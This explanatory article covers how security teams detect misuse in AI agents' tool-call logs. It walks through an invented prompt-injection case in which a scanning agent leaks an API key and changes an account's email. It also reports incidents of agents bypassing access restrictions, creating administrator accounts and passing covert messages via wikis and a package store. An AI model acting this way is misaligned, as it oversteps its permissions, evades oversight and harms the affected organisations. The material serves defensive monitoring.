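# Detecting misuse in AI agents' tool-call logs: when scanning turns into changing accounts

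## What an agent's tool-call log shows

An AI agent is a language model connected to software it can use to act, such as a browser, a database or an email account. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns a result, and the model reads the result before picking the next step. Each step is a tool call, which has a name, arguments (the details sent to the tool) and a result. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how programs record their activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives everyday examples of tool calls, such as looking up a customer's purchase history to recommend products, emailing a colleague, and completing a payment on a user's behalf.

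The tool-call log is the time-ordered record of these steps. The calls an agent makes for one task form a session and share an identifier. Each call runs under an account or credential, called the agent identity, which is distinct from the person who started the task. In practice the two are often hard to tell apart, because an agent can use the login of the employee who set it to work instead of an account of its own. A database then logs the employee's name for everything the agent does. Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, now offers identities made for agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that these build on the accounts Entra already had for applications and add objects of their own, including the "blueprint" behind an agent identity.

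Security teams care about these logs because agents act on material their owners did not write. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, points out that a single hidden instruction in a web page, a code repository or the output of a command can turn an agent against the systems it works in.

### A scanner and seven calls

AI-powered web scanners are a useful example because their job is to inspect sites. PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, training material from a company that makes web security tools, compares them with older scanners. Both kinds log in as users, crawl a site and send it requests. Older scanners match pages against known patterns, while AI scanners use a language model to read each page and choose what to test next. If the model cannot reliably distinguish the text on a page from instructions, anyone who can post a comment on the site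 can influence the scanner.

In indirect prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. PortSwigger compares it to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which an outsider gets a logged-in user's browser to perform a protected action that the outsider cannot. Here the scanner takes the browser's place. It often runs inside a company's network, with a login and access to services the public cannot reach, so the outsider can use that access through the scanner. In PortSwigger's practice exercise *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, the scanner has one user's login and can reach API keys, the secret strings that let a program act for an account.

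The log below is a similar, invented example. An engineer has asked a scanning agent to look for weaknesses in an online store, shop.example, where the agent has a test account.

| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET the home page | Page returned |
| 2 | GET product 1 | Page returned |
| 3 | GET product 2 | Page returned; its comments contain a hidden instruction |
| 4 | GET account details | Page returned, with an API key |
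| 5 | POST a public comment containing that key | Accepted |
| 6 | Request with the Host header admin.internal | Refused, status 403 |
| 7 | POST a new account email address | Accepted |

The web method GET normally fetches something and POST submits something, but the method alone doesn't show whether a call changes anything. The Host header names the site a web request is for, and a server returns the code 403 when it understands a request but refuses it. Only call 7 alters the account itself. On many sites, whoever controls the account's email address can reset its password.

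### Central collection and detection rules

Programs forward log records from many systems to one central store, called a SIEM (security information and event management) system. Analysts usually search the records there with queries instead of reading them line by line. Each product has its own names for the same facts, so the records arrive in different formats. According to Microsoft's documentation, a parser in Sentinel, the company's SIEM, translates each product's records into a shared schema with fixed column names and value formats. A single rule can then run over all of them.

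A detection rule is essentially a saved query that raises an alert when it finds a match. An analyst might start with a query that lists every tool a given agent has run in the last 24 hours. Microsoft advises teams to keep a library of such queries and turn those that prove useful in investigations into automatic rules. Its security product, Defender, stores the data for these queries in a table of cloud application events. In that table, Microsoft lists separate event types for tool calls made through a developer's kit and those made through a gateway.

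A June 2026 write-up of exercises in tricking AI web scanners proposes one such rule: alert when a single agent session reads a sensitive page and shortly afterwards writes to a place that outsiders can read. Calls 4 and 5 would trigger it. The rule is useful because it works however the hidden instruction is worded. But it works only if the log ties both calls to one session, preserves their order, and identifies what the agent read and where it wrote.

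A team's existing rules may also miss agents entirely. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts do not recognise the new type labels that Entra's sign-in logs use for agent traffic. Microsoft rates the effort of fixing this as low, and Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) notes that the records have the same format as those of other application accounts, so a team can monitor agents in much the same way.

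### The fields a record needs

Nine fields cover most of what an investigator would want to know about a call. The table gives their values for call 5, the public comment. It also compares two published formats, the tool-call record in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 version) and Microsoft Sentinel's table for agent events.

| Field | Call 5 | Shared convention, tool-call record | Sentinel, agent events |
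|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When the comment went out | Yes | Yes |
| Session identifier | The same as for the other six calls | On the record of the agent's run, one level up | Yes |
| Agent identity | The scanner's test account | One level up, and it names the software | Columns for the agent and its user account |
| Person who started the task | The engineer | No field | Columns for the acting user |
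| Tool | Web request | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | POST, with the text of the comment | Only if someone switches it on | Request details, as the source supplies them |
| Destination | The shop's public comments | No separate field | No separate column |
| Result status | Accepted | Error type, if the call failed | Result and error details |
| Preceding content | Comments on product 2, account details | Only if someone switches it on | No separate column, though there is one for the model's reasoning |

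Some of these entries are easy to misread. The convention has a field for an agent's identifier, but TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an August 2026 commentary on a software company's site, observes that this identifies which software ran, not who authorised it to act. The convention also has no field for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. The commentary attributes this to the intended reader, a developer looking for bugs, whose questions differ from an investigator's.

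The destination of a web request is usually in the arguments, so a team that does not record arguments loses it too. Recording one value may not be enough, because the address a request is sent to can differ from its Host header, as may have happened in call 6. The outcome of that call could also be missing from the log. The convention requires an error type only when the operation ended in an error, and a web tool that fetches a "403" page may count as having succeeded. The refusal would then appear only in the result, which, like the arguments, is recorded only if someone switches it on.

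Recording results also makes it possible to trace data between calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, argues that a record should connect the source of a value, the argument it became, the output of the call and whatever later used that output. In the example, such a record would link the key returned by call 4 to the text sent in call 5. A log of only tool names and times would show a page view followed by a comment, as in many harmless sessions.

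### What ordinary logs leave out

The last field in the table is the one most often missing, though it would explain the others. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found this gap in its own agents. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) reports that application logs may capture an agent's final API call without the prompt, retrieved content or tool result that led to it. For call 7, such a log would record the change of email address but not the comment on product 2. The post promotes Datadog's own product and doesn't say how often this happened, but nothing in it conflicts with the published formats. OpenTelemetry tells tool makers to leave out prompts and outputs by default because of storage cost and privacy. For live systems, it offers the alternative of keeping them in a separate store with its own access controls and putting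 only a reference in the log.

A tool-call log may also fail to show who acted. Levine and colleagues want a trace to record the human or service that began the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service checked. If the trace records only the account, it can show that an engineer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer used it or an agent did during the engineer's session.

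What Microsoft's tools record depends on their settings. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) lists the details that Defender's table of cloud events holds for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which are the time, user, application, agent and type of action. The table did not include the prompt or the response, so analysts had to open a different product to read them. By November 2026, teams could turn on more logging. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) recommends enabling "prompt evidence collection", which gives Defender snippets of what the user and the agent exchanged. Some log tables are available from the start, but teams have to configure others separately, and parts of the monitoring may require an extra licence. Coverage also depends on the kind of agent. The agents Defender lists include some coding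 agents on employees' machines and agents that a company's staff build with Microsoft's tools. They do not include Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose records arrive by another route.

The engineer's prompt would not necessarily help a team understand the seven calls, because it was an innocent request to scan a shop. The text that matters came back as the result of call 3, so the team needs the content the agent retrieved as well as the conversation. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, says teams must be able to tell where each material input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered the agent's memory.

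According to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), developers may fail to log some function calls because they don't foresee that those calls will matter to a later investigation, or an organisation may turn full logging off because it slows the system down or raises privacy concerns. Fuller records are possible, though, and Microsoft documents an agent whose tool calls, model calls and approval decisions all go to a searchable log automatically.

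### Three causes that can leave the same log

Suppose an alert fires on calls 4 and 5 and an analyst opens the session. The seven lines could have three explanations, each with a different response. If the agent obeyed the comment on product 2, the response is to delete the comment. If someone stole the scanner's login, it is to revoke the credential. If the agent went too far in pursuit of its task, with no attacker involved, it is to narrow what the agent may do.

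Even in an injection case, some calls after the hidden instruction may not be the attacker's work. In the sequence PortSwigger describes, the scanner retrieves sensitive data as part of its normal testing, and the injected text only directs where the data goes next, so call 4 could be ordinary scanning. *AgentTracer* (2026) presents a method for separating malicious calls from legitimate ones after the fact. Given a suspicious event, the method determines whether an injection was responsible and, if so, finds the source of the instruction, the call that brought it in, and the ordered chain of malicious calls, leaving out the legitimate ones in between. In the example, it would start from call 7 and work back to a comment that arrived in call 3. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs. It also requires them to contain the user's request, the model's reasoning, and the tool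 calls with their results, and few of the default settings above would record all of these.

With a stolen login, a person or a script could browse a few products and then make calls 4 to 7 directly. The shop's web log would show the same account and requests as if the agent had made them. The agent's tool-call log would show none of these requests, so comparing the two logs would expose the theft, provided somebody keeps both. The comparison would not expose a thief who logged in as the engineer and used the agent to make the calls. The damage can also extend beyond one account. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker who can add a credential to an Entra blueprint gains access to every agent identity linked to it.

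Theft can also happen without appearing in a tool-call log. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that Datadog's researchers found in the wild and reproduced in a controlled test. Commands in the add-on fetched an access token and sent it to the attacker while the software was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to run the add-on. A log of the model's decisions would show this refusal, so the attack would appear to have been blocked even though the token had already been sent.

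Overreach is the hardest of the three to show, because the evidence for it is partly the absence of an instruction. A scanner told to find weaknesses might post a key in public to demonstrate that the comment form accepts secrets, or change an email address to see whether the shop requires a password first. In a comparable case described by Goli, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines in June 2026 met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. The agency responsible learned of it twelve weeks later. To conclude that a session was overreach, an analyst has to rule out an instruction in anything the agent had read, which is impossible if the log keeps only some of that content.

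Often no single party holds all the records. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the affected organisation usually sees the agent's behaviour, while the AI vendor has detailed logs tied to an account but no efficient way to find the right session among the many running at once. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was the vendor to contact. The shop in the example would be in a similar position if the scanner belonged to somebody else. It could see that a test account had posted a key and changed its email address, but would have to ask the scanner's owner why.

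## Telling reading, writing and account-changing actions apart

To find when the seven-call session went wrong, an analyst has to sort its calls by what they did. Scanning is making calls to learn what exists in a system and how it responds. A write action is a call that changes stored state, whatever its name or HTTP method. An account-changing action is a write action that creates, deletes or alters an account, its credentials, its recovery details or its permissions. The pivot is the point in a session where scanning gives way to account-changing actions.

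In the shop example, the pivot is call 7, which replaced the account's email address. Damage can begin before the pivot. Call 5 was a write action that did harm by publishing a key in a public comment, but it didn't change any account. A refused attempt to change an account isn't a write action under these definitions, because nothing changed, but a team will still want to record the attempt.

A single call can be both scanning and a write action, because scanning is defined by a call's purpose and writing by its effect. For example, a scanner that tests a registration form by submitting it creates an account as part of its normal work. If it then goes back to crawling, it has not pivoted from scanning to changing accounts. A team can mark the first account-changing action as a possible pivot and use the calls that follow to judge whether it was one. An agent whose task is to set up accounts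 for new employees has no pivot, since it never started out scanning.

Limiting an agent to reading does not always prevent it from writing. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were limited to reading the web edited public wikis, as Willison (2026) described in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. OpenAI confirmed this after press reports, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Editing a wiki page is a write action even though it doesn't change any accounts.

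The request's method and the tool's name are useful clues to a call's class, but neither is reliable enough to decide it. Teams may prefer to rely on such labels because they are already in the log, whereas sorting calls by effect requires someone to find out what each one does.

### Safe methods in HTTP

RFC 9110, the standard that defines HTTP, calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. The four safe methods it defines are GET, which fetches a page or other resource; HEAD, which fetches only the headers that would come with it; OPTIONS, which fetches information about what the server supports; and TRACE, which has the server send the request back as it arrived. The label is meant to let programs such as search-engine crawlers follow links across a site without causing harm.

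Other standards, some older than RFC 9110, define further safe methods. IANA, which keeps the internet's technical registries, lists nine in all, including SEARCH and QUERY. A rule that treats only the four methods in RFC 9110 as safe would count the other five as writes.

HTTP classifies a request as safe based on what the client asked for, but a defender needs to know what happened. A GET request that charges an advertiser for a click can still be safe under the standard, because the client did not ask for the charge. The definition used here counts it as a write action. Applied strictly, this definition also covers any request that makes the server add a line to its own access log, so teams need an exception for that kind of bookkeeping, or nearly every call would be a write.

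The safety of methods such as GET is also only a convention. The standard tells site owners to disable unsafe actions requested with a safe method, but the server's software decides what a GET request does, and some developers ignore the rule. For example, when a user changes their email address, a site may send a confirmation link to the new one. On some sites, just opening the link, which a browser does with GET, completes the change. An agent that opened the link while reading its mail would have changed an account, but the log would record the action as another page fetch.

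Treating every POST as a write is the opposite mistake. Many developers send searches by POST because a search with many filters may not fit in a web address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, point out that nobody can readily recognise such a request as a harmless search without specific knowledge of the server and the resource. Their standard, published in June 2026, defines QUERY, a safe method that carries the search in the request body, as POST does. Where sites adopt it, investigators will be able to tell from the method that these searches are reads. But systems are more likely to log a request's address than its body, so a team that moves its searches from GET to QUERY could lose the search terms from its logs unless it also records arguments.

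A request's HTTP method is not always enough to tell whether it reads or changes data. In GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a service, "queries" read data and "mutations" change it. The project's draft standard for using the language over the web, GraphQL (2022), requires servers to accept POST and to take queries and mutations at the same address. Support for GET is optional, and a server must answer a mutation sent by GET with the code 405 and stop processing the request. On a service that follows the draft, a GET request therefore never runs a mutation, but a POST request could be a query or a mutation.

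To tell them apart, an analyst has to read the body of the request. The field that holds the operation is called "query" even when it contains a mutation, a name the draft itself calls misleading. One request can contain several operations, and another field selects the one that runs, so a rule that looks for the word "mutation" could flag a call that only read data. The status code may not show whether a mutation succeeded. For the older of two response formats, the draft recommends code 200, which normally means success, for every well-formed request, including those that fail. The analyst then has to read the response to tell a failed mutation from a successful one.

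### Tool annotations

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and the agent's software, the client, calls them. A server's developer can annotate each tool with a display title and up to four descriptions of how the tool behaves.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
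| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended range of outside systems or people | True |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. But Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

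Annotations can help a client decide when to ask a person for approval. The client might run a read-only tool automatically but show a warning before running a destructive one. But a tool's developer writes its annotations, and a dishonest or careless developer can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, states that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

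Reviewers questioned the idea from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a flag that couldn't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The project settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much to rely on them. That seems reasonable for a display name, where the worst outcome is a bad label. It is much harder to justify for `readOnlyHint`, because a client that relies on a false value may skip the confirmation that would have stopped the call.

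A company that runs its own MCP servers has better reason to trust their annotations, but even accurate annotations don't identify account changes. The maintainers advise developers to set `destructiveHint` to false on tools that only add things. Creating an administrator account, issuing an API key and granting a role are all additions, so a client that warned only about destructive tools would not warn about any of them.

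Annotations are also part of a tool's definition, whereas a log records individual calls. A server may change its list of tools over time, so a team that wants to use annotations in an investigation needs to keep the definitions that applied at the time of each call. It should also record which server each call went to, because tool names need to be unique only within one server, and an agent connected to two servers may have two different tools called "search".

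### Generic tools

The effect of some tools depends on their arguments. One example in MCP's specification is `execute_sql`, which takes a query written in SQL, the standard database language. The query can count last month's orders or change every customer's email address, and a log of tool names would show the same entry for both. Since the tool can write, an accurate annotation would have to mark it as not read-only, and a rule based on that annotation would count every sales report as a write. A name such as "run query" is also misleading because it suggests that the tool only reads.

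If the log includes arguments, a program can sort most of these calls by the SQL command they contain. For instance, SELECT normally reads data, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change it. The sorting will not be perfect, because in some databases a SELECT can run a stored function that changes data.

A shell, which lets an agent run operating-system commands, is broader still. MITRE's *Create Account* (2017), an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, recommends monitoring commands and their arguments for signs of account creation, including the commands `net user` and `useradd`. The arguments are essential because, on Windows, `net user` on its own lists a machine's accounts, but with further arguments it can create or alter one. An agent may also write a script in one call and run it in a later one, and then the later call may show only the name of a file.

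For generic tools, the best evidence often comes from the system that received the call. Windows can record event 4720 when someone creates a user account. For later changes to an account, such as a new password or group membership, MITRE's *Account Manipulation Behavior Chain Detection* (2025) lists other Windows events, including 4738 and 4728. These records show the change whichever tool made it. An analyst can match each record to a tool call by time and agent identity.

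### A classification for one application

A team can classify an application's operations once, in a list that its rules look up. The application's developers will know what most operations store. If an operation is unclear, the team can run it on a test copy and compare the stored data before and after. Part of the list for shop.example might look like this:

| Operation | Method or tool | Class |
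|---|---|---|
| View a product | GET | Read |
| Search the catalogue with filters | POST | Read |
| Add a product to the basket | POST | Write action |
| Post a public comment | POST | Write action |
| Change the display name | POST | Account-changing: profile edit |
| Open the link that confirms a new email address | GET | Account-changing: recovery email |
| Create an API key | POST | Account-changing: new token |
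| Close the account | DELETE | Account-changing: deletion |
| Run a sales report | "Run query" tool | Depends on the query |

The five POST operations fall into three classes, and one of the two GET operations, the confirmation link, changes an account. A rule based only on the HTTP method would miss that link and flag catalogue searches.

Scanning becomes visible over several calls, for example when an agent opens many unrelated pages or repeats a request with small variations. It is not a separate class because one page view isn't enough to tell whether an agent is exploring.

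The list will go out of date whenever the developers add a feature. The cautious choice is to follow MCP and treat an unknown operation as a write until someone has checked it. This will cause some false alarms after each release, but treating unknown operations as reads would misclassify any new way of changing accounts.

### Account-changing actions in order of severity

Changing a profile picture and deleting an administrator are both account-changing actions, so a team also needs to rank such actions by urgency. The table below lists them from least to most severe, with the closest ATT&CK technique for each.

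| Action | Main consequence | Undoing it | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile edit | A name, picture or similar detail changes | Restore the old value | Usually none |
| New recovery email | Whoever holds the address may be able to reset the password | Restore the address and check for resets | Account Manipulation |
| New password or second factor | The owner may lose access and someone else may gain it | Reset it, if the recovery details are still sound | Account Manipulation or Account Access Removal |
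| New token | A program can use the account, possibly even after a password change | Find the token and revoke it | Account Manipulation |
| New account | Someone has a way in that does not depend on the original account | Remove the account and whatever it set up | Create Account |
| New role | An account can do more than before | Withdraw the role, though anything done with it remains | Account Manipulation |
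| Deletion | The owner loses the account and perhaps its data | Restore it, if the service kept a copy | Account Access Removal |

The order is a rule of thumb. It ranks a new recovery email below a new password because the owner can still log in and reverse the change. But a changed recovery email can go unnoticed for months, while an owner who is locked out finds out at the next login. A token is also easy to overlook because the owner's password still works.

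Severity and reversibility don't always match. Granting a role ranks near the top in severity because of what someone could do with it before an administrator withdraws it, even though withdrawing it takes seconds. Deletions vary in how reversible they are. An HTTP DELETE request is a request to remove a resource, but the server's design determines whether the underlying data is removed too. A 202 response means the server has accepted the request but not yet carried it out, so there may still be time to stop it.

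The seriousness of a change depends as much on the account as on the action. Changing the recovery email of the only administrator is more serious than deleting a test account. Later steps can also make an earlier one more serious. MITRE's *Create Account* describes attackers who create a cloud account and then give it extra credentials or roles, which makes it far more useful to them. Attackers may instead create accounts with access to only one service, because defenders are less likely to notice them.

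In cloud services, one organisation can grant permissions to another's accounts. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) notes that attackers may give a role to an account of their own outside the victim's organisation. They then don't need to create or alter an account inside it. A team that watches only its own list of accounts would see no change, so it also has to watch grants of permission.

Deletion comes last because it can shut out the people who would repair the damage. MITRE's *Account Access Removal* (2019) records that the criminal group LAPSUS$ removed an organisation's global administrator accounts and locked it out completely. Another group, Akira, deletes administrator accounts before encrypting a victim's files. MITRE considers this technique hard to prevent because attackers rely on ordinary system features. Administrators need to be able to delete accounts, so defenders depend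 heavily on noticing when the wrong party does it.

### Matching the classes to ATT&CK

ATT&CK sorts techniques by the attacker's goal, which it calls a tactic, while the classes here depend on an action's effect, so the two sets of categories don't match exactly. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* covers any action that preserves or modifies an attacker's access to a compromised account, such as changing credentials or permission groups. Changing a display name would rarely qualify. Changing a password qualifies if the attacker wants to keep using the account, but it counts as *Account Access Removal* if the aim is to lock the owner out, and the log entry could be identical in both cases.

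All these techniques also describe what an attacker does. When an agent changes an account because it went too far with its task, there is no attacker, and an ATT&CK label on the alert could mislead whoever reads it. The labels are still worth recording because a team can use them to look up advice on detecting similar changes and to compare cases with other organisations.

Scanning corresponds mainly to MITRE's Discovery tactic, which covers ways of learning about a system and its internal network. One of its techniques is Account Discovery, in which an attacker tries to get a list of valid accounts, usernames or email addresses. An agent that calls a tool to list every user of an application leaves the same kind of trace whether it is taking an inventory or looking for a target.

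MITRE's Discovery tactic generally applies to attackers who are already inside. Web scanners typically check a site for known weaknesses and try a long list of common names to find unlinked pages. MITRE places both activities under a separate tactic, Reconnaissance. An AI scanner with a login may combine them with Account Discovery in the same session, so a team that maps scanning to Discovery alone would leave out much of a scanner's ordinary work.

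In ATT&CK's terms, a session that pivots moves from Discovery or Reconnaissance to a tactic with a different goal. Create Account belongs to Persistence (keeping access), and Account Access Removal belongs to Impact, which includes denying access to others. Account Manipulation can keep or extend access. If an agent lists an application's users and then grants one of them a new role, an analyst could label the first call Account Discovery and the second Account Manipulation, and would place the pivot at the second call.

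## Write actions from an identity that should only read

Once a team has sorted its operations into classes, it can write a simple rule that raises an alert whenever an agent that should only read tries to write. The rule needs a list of those agents, which is harder to draw up than it sounds because people call an agent "read-only" for three different reasons.

### Three meanings of "read-only"

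Permissions enforce a limit because the system that receives a call checks what the agent's identity may do and refuses anything else. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes one way to set this up. The agent has a role, which is a bundle of permissions, and its software requests temporary credentials with an extra policy called ReadOnlyAccess. Those credentials permit only what both the role and the policy allow, so even an agent with a broad role can only read.

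A declared limit exists only in a description of the agent, such as its instructions or the annotations on its tools, so nothing stops the agent from exceeding it. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol want any guarantee to come from the authorisation layer or the runtime rather than from annotations.

An observed limit is a pattern in an agent's past calls rather than a rule someone set. *Tool Call Analysis for AI Attack Detection* (Ben Naim, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has only ever sent SELECT commands to a database table and now sends an UPDATE. The UPDATE is unusual only compared with that agent's own history, because the same command would be routine from an agent whose job includes writing.

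| Limit | What a write looks like in the log | What the entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | A refused attempt | Something led the agent to try |
| Declared | A successful call | The agent did what its owners said it would not do |
| Observed | A successful call, the first of its kind | Something new happened, perhaps for a good reason |

If a write succeeds despite a read-only limit that was supposed to be enforced, the team was wrong about the identity's permissions, which is more worrying than any entry in the table.

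Some enforced limits depend on tools being labeled correctly. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* provides a policy that refuses calls to any tool without a read-only annotation. A tool falsely annotated as read-only still runs, and the log shows a successful call to a "read-only" tool.

A credential's name is an even weaker guide. OpenAI gave agents in its research environment access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, to install what they needed. Many of them shared what OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion calls "reader" credentials. Agents used these to leave each other messages as files in the store, without exploiting a vulnerability. The earliest file OpenAI knows agents wrote there dates from 20 April 2026. Anyone who assumed from the name that "reader" credentials could only read would have had no reason to look for writes.

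### The rule in pseudocode

The rule takes four inputs: the agent identity, the class of the operation, the result, and a list of approved exceptions.

```
for each tool call:
    limit = read-only limit for this agent identity
            (enforced, declared, observed or none)
    class = class of the operation requested
            (read, write or account-changing; unknown = write)

    if limit is none, or class is read:
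        go to the next call

    if an approved exception covers this identity,
       operation, target and time:
        record the call and go to the next one

    if the result is "refused":
        if class is account-changing, or refusals keep coming:
            medium alert
        otherwise:
            record for review

    otherwise (accepted, or result unknown):
        if limit is enforced:             urgent alert
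        else if class is account-changing: urgent alert
        else if limit is declared:        medium alert
        else:                             low alert
```

The class depends on the requested action, so the rule also covers refused attempts. An unknown result counts as accepted because some logs do not record refusals. A team could reasonably choose different alert levels.

In the shop example, the scanner's test account could post comments and edit its own details, so no enforced limit applied. If the team had declared that the scanner should only read, the rule would raise no alert on calls 1 to 4, a medium alert on call 5 and an urgent alert on call 7. The table shows how the outcome changes with the kind of limit.

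| Call | Enforced | Declared | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, public comment | Refused, recorded for review | Accepted, medium alert | Accepted, low alert |
| 7, new email address | Refused, medium alert | Accepted, urgent alert | Accepted, urgent alert |

Only the enforced limit would have kept the API key off the public page. The rule also rates call 5 too low, because it detects the comment but does not check the text for secrets. Still, the alert on call 5 comes before the change of email address, so a team that responded fast enough could stop the session and prevent that change.

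### Refused attempts as a signal

Security companies have had trouble deciding how seriously to treat a refused request. Elastic, which makes a SIEM, wrote a rule called *Kubernetes Denied Service Account Request* for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The rule raised a medium-severity alert whenever Kubernetes refused a request from a service account, which is an account that programs use to log in. Elastic reasoned that programs behave predictably, so a service account should never make a request it lacks permission for.

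A narrower version, Elastic's *Kubernetes Denied Service Account Request via Unusual User Agent* (2022), fires only if the user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself in a request, is new among the requests refused in the past seven days. Its severity is low. Elastic still writes in the rule's description that such requests should never happen, but in the notes on false positives it calls them "normal and expected behavior". Elastic retired the rule in August 2026 because another of its rules already covered the same events.

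Both statements can be true of different accounts. An account with well-chosen permissions is rarely refused, but many accounts have permissions that do not quite fit their work. Agents probably add to the refusals, since a model chooses its steps as it goes and may try something to see if it works.

Refused writes are a subset of refused requests, and they deserve more attention. *Kubernetes Forbidden Creation Request*, a rule on detection.fyi, a site that collects detection rules, alerts only when Kubernetes refuses an attempt to create a resource. Other queries exclude refusals. Kale (2026), in *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale*, gives a Kubernetes log search that lists only the successful requests from agent accounts. That search would miss an agent that was repeatedly blocked by an enforced limit, though it would find one that broke a declared limit.

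### Hard cases

Active scanners normally submit forms, so a plain read-only limit does not suit them. The team can instead write narrow exceptions, such as letting the scanner post comments on one test product this week. An exception for comments anywhere in the shop would silence the alert on call 5. The exception should not cover changes to the scanner's own email address or password. To test those forms, the team can give the scanner a throwaway account.

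Knowing that an agent is a scanner can also lead people to dismiss a real warning. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port sweeps (systematic checks for reachable services) inside its research environment. Responders traced them to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The day before, agents in such an evaluation had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, a shared package store, and created two administrator accounts there. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July. Cybersecurity evaluations normally involve probing, but not creating administrators on a shared package store. An exception that named the permitted operations would have distinguished between them.

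A first write after months of reading may be legitimate, such as when an agent that produces sales reports corrects a wrong price. The analyst should check whether someone recently gave the agent a new tool, permission or task. AWS warns that developers often add permissions one at a time without removing old ones, so an agent that began as read-only can gradually become able to write and delete. The alert is then useful even if the write was harmless, because the team learns from it that its description of the agent is out of date.

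A rule that looks back only seven days, like Elastic's, would treat a monthly job as new every time. Replacing an agent can also make it look new. Google Cloud derives an agent's identity from the resource that hosts it, so deleting and redeploying an agent gives it a new identity, even if its name and code stay the same. The new identity has no record of past calls, and the agent's old entry in the list of read-only agents no longer applies.

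Session and cache writes are more of a nuisance than a threat. A shop may store a list of recently viewed products, and a package store may save a copy of each package that someone requests. A team can treat these as reads when the server decides what to store, but any call that stores content chosen by the caller is a write action, however small. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used MKCOL, an HTTP method that makes a directory, to create directories in Artifactory, a package store, whose names were messages to other agents. A team that had dismissed every change to the package store as caching would have missed these messages.

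According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent that created the message directories did so without logging in. There would be no identity for a rule to look up, so the list needs an entry that limits anonymous callers to reading.

Finally, a user may have asked for the change. If the engineer tells the scanner to give the test account a new email address, call 7 is what the engineer wanted, provided the address is the right one. The rule needs a record of that approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that each agent carry a token naming the person it acts for, the task, the tools and classes of action allowed, the permitted destinations for data, a budget and an expiry time. The rule could read the exception from such a token. But permission to change an email address doesn't cover every possible new address. *Rethinking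 Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation, which could include the new address.

Letting software infer the approval from the conversation is riskier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that derive permissions from a request in ordinary language, and warns that the request may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader permissions than the user intended. Having the person confirm the approval on a separate screen is safer because text on a web page cannot trigger the confirmation.

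### Shared and borrowed identities

The rule can fail if more than one party uses the identity in the log. Suppose a reporting agent shares a service account with an agent that issues refunds, so the account must be able to write. If the team leaves the account off the read-only list, the rule misses any write by the reporting agent. If the team adds it, every refund raises an alert. An agent that works under its user's login causes a similar problem, since the user is allowed to write.

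Both arrangements are common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run under a person's identity. Only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, and many organisations used several methods at once. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, sponsored the survey. Most organisations (68%) said they could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, and 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to whoever or whatever started it. The 68% is the survey's best-known figure, but the best-known version leaves out "very", which overstates the result a little.

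A dedicated identity shows which agent made a write, but not always whom to ask about it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to agents that serve many people in organisations that do not record who each task was for.

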